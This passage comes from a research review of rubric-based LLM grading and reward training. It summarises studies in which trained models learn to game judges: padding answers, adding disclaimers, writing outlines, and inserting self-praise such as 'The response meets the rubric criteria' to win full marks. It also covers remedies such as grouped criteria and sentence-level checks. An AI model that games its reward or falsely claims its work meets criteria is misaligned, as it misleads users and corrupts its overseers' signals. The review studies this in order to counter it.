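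The main argument for this instruction is that it gives every grader the same standard. Aich and colleagues created the opposite case, which they call "ungrounded verification", by removing the expected values and named sources from good criteria. The altered criteria still require a correct answer but give the grader nothing to check it against. One grader may rely on memory, another may search, and a third may trust a confident tone. Writing the fact into the criterion should reduce the disagreements that result. It also protects the scores from changes on the web and from failed searches like those in CompareDR.

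The Arabic benchmark by Abdoli and colleagues provides indirect evidence for this. Its linguistic questions are mostly about word forms, sentence structure and other things a rubric can spell out, while its cultural questions more often require a native speaker's sense of what is authentic. The table shows by how many percentage points, on average, each judge's scores differed from the native speakers' scores.

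| Judge | Cultural questions | Linguistic questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 13.3 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.4 | 10.6 | 4.8 |

Abdoli and colleagues blame criteria that rely on unstated knowledge. They labelled each criterion as explicit or implicit but left comparing the two for future work, so these figures support their explanation but don't establish it. Another possible explanation is that the cultural questions carried more penalty points, which would leave more room for scores to differ.

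### False claims that cost nothing

The same instruction excludes whatever the rubric's author can't write into a criterion. This matters more for a research report than for a short answer, because nobody can list in advance every false claim a long report might contain.

Suppose a user asks for a report on the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the grader uses this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
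| Names Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier as the winners | 3 |
| States that they won for methods of producing attosecond pulses of light | 3 |
| Explains that an attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second | 2 |
| Mentions a medical use of the pulses | 1 |
| Has clear headings | 1 |

One report meets all five criteria but falsely claims that the three winners did the work together in a single Paris laboratory and that hospitals now routinely use the pulses to diagnose cancer. It still scores 10 out of 10, and the false claim about hospitals earns the point for a medical use. An accurate report that doesn't discuss medicine scores 9. All graders could agree on these scores because the criteria are clear and need no search.

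A criterion such as "contains no factual errors" would cover the false claims, but a grader would need outside knowledge to apply it. The instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also discourage a global criterion such as "overall correct" when more detailed criteria cover the same ground, to avoid penalizing one mistake twice. But the detailed criteria cover only the mistakes that the rubric's writer thought of, so the global one may be the only protection against the rest.

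Rubric writers can anticipate more mistakes if they see some answers first. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* tested this on pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone, and 66.8% when the model also saw sample answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, rubrics written from the question alone lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 41.5%, and adding sample answers only brought it nearly back to where it started, at 56.0%. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from anticipating factual errors.

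Abdoli and colleagues went further and had a native speaker add penalties after reading each answer. One question asked what Iraqis call the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar banknotes, whose everyday names come from their red and green colours. The model Muse Spark gave neither name and scored 0 out of 37 under the original criteria, the same as an answer that admitted ignorance. It also gave the wrong names for several sums of money and wrongly traced the naming custom to inflation after 2003. Penalties for these and other errors lowered its score to −26.

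With this method, unforeseen errors affect the score, but an expert has to read every answer, which removes most of the savings from using an LLM judge. The score also depends on how strict the expert is. Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian experts wrote fewer penalties than the Iraqi ones and passed answers more readily.

Each penalty described an error that the native speaker had already found in that answer, so a judge only had to confirm it. Four of the five judges still gave higher scores than the native speakers, by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points on average. These averages don't show how much of the difference came from errors the judges failed to confirm and how much came from undeserved credit on the other criteria.

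## Training a model on a rubric made mostly of things to include

When a rubric doesn't penalize a false claim, one report gets a higher grade than it deserves. The consequences are larger when developers train a model on the grades, because the model learns to write whatever scored well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of this method, rubric-based reinforcement learning, for open-ended questions whose answers no program can check.

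### How the training works

Each round starts with a prompt and its rubric. *RubricHub* (2026) is a collection of about 110,000 questions with automatically generated rubrics. One of the questions is how the pH of water depends on temperature. Under its rubric, a response earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and isn't always 7, 9 points for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 points for noting that a pH value should be reported with the temperature of the measurement.

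The model then writes several answers, often 8 or 16. An LLM judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and a program turns the verdicts into a reward. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the answers with one another. Answer i has an advantage of

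Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R.

Suppose the rubric had only these three criteria, worth 23 points in total, and four answers earned 10, 14, 19 and 23 points. Their advantages would be −1.32, −0.51, 0.51 and 1.32. The update would make the model more likely to write answers like the last two and less likely to write ones like the first two.

A criterion that all the answers meet cancels out of this calculation, so it has no effect on that round's update. The update also reinforces a high-scoring answer as a whole, so if the best answer contains a false statement that no criterion covers, the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

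Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers, and wanted each criterion to be usable without outside context or specialist knowledge. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best model trained on these criteria scored up to 31% higher than one trained on a single overall rating. But because HealthBench also uses rubrics, it may miss some of the same faults as the rubric-based reward.

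### Credits that stronger judges rejected

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how far a rising reward reflects better answers. They trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from *RubricHub*. In each subject they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers under the same rubrics.

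Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise under the weak judge in medicine.

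Some of these errors don't come from training. In 10.3% of its verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that most of the panel judged unmet. The panel found only about 29% of the criteria met, and GPT-4o-mini missed some of those, so roughly a third of the credits it gave were wrong even before training.

The later rise could mean that the model was learning to exploit the weak judge's errors. The weak judge's scores kept rising, while the panel's medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Ordinary mistakes might also have become a larger share of the new credits because real improvements had run out, but then the weak judge's scores should have levelled off along with the panel's.

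Another judge scored the models on HealthBench, and the scores followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By this measure, even training with the weak judge left the model better than it started.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types. The invented answers in the last column illustrate these types, using a criterion that requires an answer to state that plasma increases more than red blood cells during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

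| Error | Share | Case from the study | Answer that would wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Several examples passed, though the criterion required explanations of at least three | "Plasma increases more than red blood cells." |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | A recommendation passed without the required reason for it | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, even with enough iron." |
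| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | An answer passed because it was on the right topic, though it lacked the specific claim | "Blood volume rises during pregnancy." |

A careful reader could often avoid these errors without any outside source, and the judge's instructions required an answer to meet every part of a criterion. But the study can't rule out that the judges also lacked knowledge. GPT-5.4 described each error in one sentence, under instructions to leave out the subject matter and name only a structural failure. In those descriptions, a judge that didn't know the difference between more blood and diluted blood would look the same as one that read carelessly.

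The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers, its members' agreement with medical and science experts scored 79 to 81 out of 100 (macro-F1). GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may therefore have been correct. Each setup also had only one training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

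*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with newer Qwen3 models. The score GPT-4o-mini gave the 8-billion-parameter model on a hard part of HealthBench climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then declined. When GPT-4o-mini made an error, it nearly always gave credit the answer didn't deserve. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

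The proposed remedy is to leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no trick raises the reward every time. With 50% left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 30.1% on the health questions, compared with 28.2% without the remedy, and 57.4% on research questions, compared with 50.4%. The research score still fell well below its peak of 69.8%, so the remedy slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

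Another remedy is to stop training before the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the model has learned to write such answers without being shown the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and with the weak judge, both peaked partway through training. Computing it requires no outside judge, but it can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

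### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Those omissions matter even when the judge applies the rubric well. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a 1-to-7 scale, and the corresponding changes on HealthBench questions.

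| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The panel's instructions for this comparison favored shorter answers when error rates were equal. They told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale also counts errors, giving 5 for one or two false claims and 3 for three or four. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. If an answer with 20 claims has one false claim, it gets a 5, while an answer with 55 claims and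 the same error rate has about three false claims and gets a 3.

The study's claim counts support this explanation. As training changed the answers to a given prompt, answers with more of the required content made more claims, including more false ones, but the share of false claims hardly changed. The lower correctness rating may therefore come mostly from longer answers. The extra false claims still matter, since a patient who reads three false claims is worse off than one who reads one.

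The biggest loss was in conciseness, which a judge can assess from the text alone. The training therefore favoured what the rubric listed, rather than simply favouring text-only qualities over grounded ones.

### Things to include and things to avoid

To find out what the rubrics rewarded, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalize errors or other unwanted content, carried only 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither group. The table shows the percentage of criteria, by weight, that the answers met. (Some changes differ by 0.1 because of rounding.)

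| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Topic mentions | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +14.9 |
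| Bans on unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −2.0 |

About half of the weight in these rubrics was for specific statements, such as the one about plasma, which test knowledge even though a judge can check for them by reading. But the model improved most on what was easiest to add. Safety disclaimers more than doubled, while the separate safety rating fell slightly.

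The reward did little to discourage unwanted content. The improvement on presence criteria added about 13.4 percentage points to the average reward (0.902 × 14.9), while the decline on absence criteria subtracted only about 0.2 points (0.086 × 2.0).

The small rise in verified correctness is surprising, because the same panel rated the trained model's answers as less correct when judging without a rubric. The same contradiction appears on HealthBench, where verified correctness rose by 4.7 points. The rubric's criteria may cover particular facts, whereas the rating without a rubric covers every claim. Or the judges may have checked less carefully for errors when correctness was one item on a long list, which would be a drawback of mixing criteria. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

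On HealthBench, presence criteria carried 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%. The share of presence criteria met rose from 40.6% to 49.3%, while the share of absence criteria met barely changed, from 71.2% to 70.9%. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the weaker effects on HealthBench consistent with its more balanced rubrics. But that balance can't explain why the ratings judges gave without a rubric fell less, because the model never trained on HealthBench rubrics and those judges didn't see them. A more likely reason is that the answers to these questions grew only 1.7 times as long.

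The link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation, as the paper acknowledges. For the same prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (r = 0.53), but meeting more absence criteria had no such link with length. This is consistent with the rubric teaching the model to add material, but it doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and argues that it results partly from the way rubrics add up points.

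### Changing what the reward counts

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by changing the reward. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical data as the earlier study, but used a different judge. Under the standard reward, the share of presence criteria met rose by 15.0 points and the share of absence criteria met fell by 3.2 points, similar to the earlier results.

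The researchers then tried three changes. In the first, a language model raised the weights of the absence criteria. In the second, the researchers added two general criteria requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and correct. In the third, the judge checked each sentence for necessity and correctness, and the reward combined the share of sentences that passed with the usual rubric score. GPT-5.4 compared the resulting answers with the original model's, using the same instructions as the panel without a rubric.

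| Reward | Preferred to the original model | Average length in characters | Factual correctness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 2,432 | 4.90 |
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 | 3.77 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 | – |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 | 3.76 |
| Each sentence checked | 68.0% | 3,533 | 4.81 |

Giving absence criteria more weight therefore did little on its own, possibly because the judge gives each criterion a single yes or no for the whole answer. If an answer has ten false sentences, correcting five doesn't raise the score, because the answer still contains errors. If the judge checked each sentence separately, every correction would raise the score.

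This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reward. It suggests that much of the decline happened because the standard reward didn't penalize unnecessary and false sentences. But the successful reward favored qualities that the final comparison also emphasized, and it only brought factual correctness back to about the original level. In both training and evaluation, a language model judged the facts without sources.

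The extra length could make answers worse. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model trained on the standard reward repeatedly signed off with "Stay well!" and then began another version of its answer. When asked for the work that a force does on a particle moving around a circle, the model correctly calculated 2π, then added a "verification" step that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero. It kept the correct answer but didn't resolve the contradiction.

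### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A model can also learn to describe a good answer instead of writing one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and excessive length among the typical exploits. In *OPD Before RL* (October 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues measured how common self-praise became during training on science questions.

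Their baseline model first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to score as high as possible on it. It was then trained on rubric rewards from the judge Qwen3-32B. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers as containing claims that they were correct or met the rubric. When a prompt asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics, the model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to a different model's answer that contained actual formulas.

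Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time requiring it to quote supporting text and give no credit for a claim of correctness alone. The average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the new grading, and removing credits with missing or empty quotations lowered the average by only another 0.018 points. The judge could therefore recognize most of the empty claims when told to look for them.

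Inflated scores can also stop the training from improving the answers. At step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. When the rewards are equal, the rubric doesn't make the update favor a real derivation over an empty claim.

In another run, the larger model was told to write a complete answer using the rubric, but was not told to maximize its score. The trained model then began to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs" and got 30 out of 30. By step 896, the researchers' search flagged 42.6% of its answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362.

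These results don't show that all rubric-trained models behave this way. Under the researchers' method, the smaller model first wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on them. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers at step 600, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889. This small drop doesn't prove that the stricter grading was fair to honest answers, because the judge regraded only the flagged answers.

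## Weighted sums, grouped criteria and other ways to combine scores

Even if a judge rejected every empty claim, the way a program combines the verdicts could still make the reward misleading. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 study, attributes much of the damage from rubric training to additive aggregation, which lets a model make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easier ones.

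The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from *RubricHub* and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score its answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The training used neither set. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

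When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion required that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it might distract the parent from seeking care. A grader can judge that from the text alone, so a drop in appropriateness doesn't necessarily mean a drop in factual correctness.

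### Why a sum favours cheap criteria

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward is Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ, and raising pᵢ adds wᵢ / Σ wᵢ times the increase. That rate doesn't depend on how hard the improvement was or what else the answer gets wrong. Most models can easily add a reminder to drink water, while correct triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack. If the two criteria carry equal weight, training can raise the reward faster by teaching the model to add the reminder than by improving its triage.

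Before training the model, the researchers tested this by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. For the middle column, they kept the same criteria, word for word, but gave points only when an answer met every criterion in a group. ProRubric, the study's own method, also rewrites the groups.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
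|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer that lost its key advice but named one more item would gain about 6 points. Grouping removed the gain from naming the item but hardly increased the penalty for deleting the advice, possibly because a group that already fails can't lose more points. The test is therefore better evidence that sums give too much credit for naming items than that grouping protects the key advice.

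### Groups that count only as a whole

ProRubric starts with a language model that sorts a question's criteria, typically 20 to 30 of them, into two to five groups. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, where complying with a penalty criterion means avoiding the unwanted content. If group k has a total weight of Wₖ, the reward is

R = Σ Wₖsₖ / Σ Wₖ, where sₖ = Π qᵢ over the criteria in group k.

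One failure makes the product zero, so the group earns nothing. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward changes with pᵢ at the rate

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / Σ Wₖ) × Π pⱼ over the other criteria in group k.

An improvement is therefore worth more when the rest of its group is likely to hold.

Suppose a rubric has one hard triage criterion and two easy ones (a reminder to drink water and a definition of fever). All three have equal weight and belong to one group. The model starts with a 20% chance of meeting the triage criterion and a 50% chance of meeting each easy one.

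| Chance of meeting triage, water, definition | Expected reward, weighted sum | Expected reward, one group |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 50% (start) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 20%, 100%, 100% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0%, 100%, 100% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 60%, 50%, 50% | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 60%, 100%, 100% | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Under the sum, the reward always rises at a rate of 1/3 with the probability of meeting each criterion. A model that always meets the easy criteria but never meets the triage criterion still raises its reward from 0.40 to 0.67. In the group, the rate starts at 0.25 for triage and 0.10 for each easy criterion, and the rate for triage reaches 1 once the model always meets the easy ones. The model can still learn the easy criteria first, but meeting them adds no reward unless it also meets the triage criterion.

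This protection applies only within a group, because ProRubric still adds the group scores together. In one example from the study, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The 32 criteria form four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three groups still earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

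ProRubric also rewrites each group of criteria as a paragraph that includes what would make an answer fail. In the accident example, an answer fails the first group if it presents the situation as not urgent. The judge gives one verdict for each paragraph instead of multiplying separate verdicts.

### What the controls rule out

The researchers varied the reward in other ways to find out what caused the fall. The penalty in the table discourages the model from drifting from its untrained version.

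| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, moderate penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, strong penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
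| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, moderate penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost under the sum, and it also raised coverage. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10 also improved on the sum, so the strict all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. In the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself. Putting every criterion into a single group gave an appropriateness of 36.9 but a coverage of only 33.5. In about two thirds of the sets of answers, every answer then received the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from those sets.

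Cutting the answers by 42% did not help, so length alone can't explain the fall. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and every version that scored close to the untrained model also wrote answers of similar length.

The researchers conclude that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. That fits the results for the weighted sum, but ProRubric with a moderate penalty kept almost half of its gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness, so it may be a better compromise than ProRubric alone.

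Two other judges ranked the untrained model first, ProRubric second and the weighted sum third. The size of the fall depended on the judge, and was only 8 points (from 78.0 to 69.8) with a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 versus 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure), but the gap was wider on criteria about response complexity (0.45 versus 0.57).

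The training data don't seem to be the cause either. When the researchers trained the model to imitate *RubricHub*'s published answers, each of which had the highest rubric score of six candidates, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and the overall HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. However, the model's score on a hard science test fell from 41.1 to 36.0. This is a looser control than the others because the model learned from finished answers instead of its own attempts.

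### Bad addition or missing criteria

Regrouping the same words recovered 8.9 points, and the worst of its three runs (31.9) beat the best run with the sum (28.4). Mahmoud and colleagues had explained a similar decline by the failures that rubrics leave out, but regrouping should not have helped if omissions were the whole explanation.

Addition appears to be only part of the explanation, because a new criterion helped even when scores were still summed. When the researchers added a criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, appropriateness under the sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2. Adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1. The criterion alone gained 8.2 points, ProRubric alone gained 10.8, and the two together gained 17.1, so they seem to fix mostly different problems. However, the new criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria, so some of its benefit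 comes from training the model on nearly what the test measures. Even with both changes, the model scored 11 points below its untrained version.

The edits made before training also fit the view that summing scores and omitting criteria explain different effects. Summing explains why naming an item raised the score so much, since the gain disappeared when the same criteria were grouped. Omission explains why a needless test didn't lower the score, since no criterion forbade it, and the score fell when ProRubric's failure clauses penalised it. Giving the whole checklist a single score separates the two explanations less cleanly, because the judge can then mark down padding that no criterion mentions.

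Ryu and colleagues had much less success with their two general criteria for necessity and correctness. Weight may explain part of the difference. The new criterion in the ProRubric study had the same weight as an average group, which is a fifth of the total when it is added to four groups.

### Where judges preferred the trained model

The researchers repeated the training for science, dialogue and writing. Two judges then compared the answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts. The last two columns use four general criteria for appropriateness, including whether an answer avoids unnecessary material.

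| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6 Luna preferred untrained | Change in appropriateness, sum | Change, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro overwhelmingly preferred the trained model even though it scored that model lower for appropriateness. The trained model's answers were more complete but much more repetitive, and the extra content apparently outweighed the length in the judge's preference. Which answer is worse can therefore depend on whether the reader wants a thorough account or a quick decision.

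Merely naming items explains only part of this pattern. In medicine, adding correct, relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points, about three times as much as naming an item. In science, where criteria require things like derivations, naming an item did not raise the reward, but extra material still raised it by 10.8 points. The sum therefore rewards quantity even when the criteria test real knowledge. The study does not explain why writing improved.

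### Weights based on importance

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum but changes the weights. In its example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France loses to a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing.

Their method asks a language model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders. A table A records the results: aᵢⱼ is a fixed number α above 1 if criterion i wins both times, 1/α if it loses both times, and 1 otherwise. The weights are the solution of

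Aw = λw

with the largest λ, scaled to sum to 1. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model reconsiders them.

Suppose a rubric has one factual criterion and two stylistic ones, and the factual criterion has α = 3 times the weight of each stylistic one. The weights are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so a correct answer that fails both stylistic criteria scores 0.6, and a wrong answer that meets both scores 0.4. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 0.33 and the wrong one 0.67. If there are four stylistic criteria and α is still 3, the factual criterion's weight is only 3/7, and a wrong answer that meets all four scores higher than a correct answer that meets none.

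On six sets of paired answers, these weights chose the better answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. The researchers picked α separately for each set, which could inflate the results, although accuracy changed little once α was at least 2. As a training reward, the weights raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard to 59.8%, compared with 56.2% for equal weights. After a correction for style, the rates were 58.1% and 56.9%, so style may account for much of the lead.

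The ProRubric study had no such success when it tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed the points for formatting and duplicates. In a rubric with 30 equal criteria, tripling the weight of one raises its share only from 3.3% to 9.4%, so a model can still make up for missing it. Better weights may help a judge rank existing answers but still fail to stop a model in training from finding easy points. Weighting correctness more heavily also does little if the judge gives every answer the same verdict on it.

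### A precision term

FORK, the sentence-by-sentence reward from Ryu and colleagues, treats the usual rubric score as recall and the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct as precision. To judge necessity, each criterion has one unit of credit, which the program divides among the sentences that help to meet it. Three sentences that repeat the same point get a third each, and sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. The reward combines precision P and recall R as

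(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where a larger β gives more weight to recall.

With β = 1, an answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.3 gets 0.44, while one with 0.55 on both gets 0.55. A simple average would give both answers 0.55. When the researchers trained with the average instead, the model again made up for a loss on one measure with a gain on the other. Recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, while precision was slightly higher (55.3% compared with 53.2%).

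The standard reward gave a recall of 35.7% and a precision of 25.5%. With β = 1.25, FORK matched that recall at 35.8% and reached a precision of 49.0%, slightly above the untrained model's 46.6%. There were also gains on other questions. On HealthBench, GPT-5.4 preferred the β = 1 version to the untrained model in 74.1% of comparisons, compared with 7.1% for the version trained with the standard reward.

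FORK thus penalizes false sentences that no criterion covers, which grouping criteria can't do. But its test of necessity still depends on the rubric, so a useful warning that the rubric's writer forgot would count against the answer. The training judge was also better at assessing correctness than necessity. Its verdicts correlated with the majority view of three frontier models at 0.70 for correctness and 0.53 for necessity.

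### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout*, a method from Yang and colleagues, also sums the criterion scores, but it ignores a random share of the criteria at each step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

If the program drops each criterion with probability f, one answer's average lead over another shrinks to 1 − f times its full size. The variance of the lead is

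f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²dₖ²

where dₖ is the difference between the two answers' verdicts on criterion k. Suppose one answer leads by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 points because of ten criteria worth a point each. With f = 0.5, both leads average 5 points, but their standard deviations are 5 and 1.6. A lead that depends on one trick is therefore a much less reliable guide for training. On average, though, the rate of exchange between criteria hasn't changed.

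The method seems to have helped substance more than style. Late in training on medical questions, dropping half the criteria raised the share of context-awareness criteria met from 31.3% to 44.0%, while communication criteria hardly changed (35.4% to 35.9%). Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Each setting had only one run, so small differences could be due to chance.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each is removed independently with 50% probability, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards the same behaviour. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers to the same prompt differed most scored 27.0%, worse than the 28.2% from leaving the weights unchanged.

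### Weighting by the judge's confidence

In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give less weight to verdicts the judge is unsure of. They note that format is usually easy to judge, while tone, helpfulness and the quality of the content are harder. Their method could therefore shift grades further toward format.

The judge applies each criterion six times, with the instructions worded differently each time. The majority decides the verdict v, and the average of the six votes, v̂, shows how far they agreed. The program compares this agreement with about 2,000 earlier verdicts whose correct answers are known. For each earlier verdict, the error sᵢ is the distance between the average vote and the correct answer. Before scaling, the new verdict's weight is

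(1 + number of earlier verdicts with sᵢ ≥ |v̂ − v|) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of earlier verdicts. This is a conformal p-value, a measure of how ordinary the new verdict would look among the earlier ones if it were correct.

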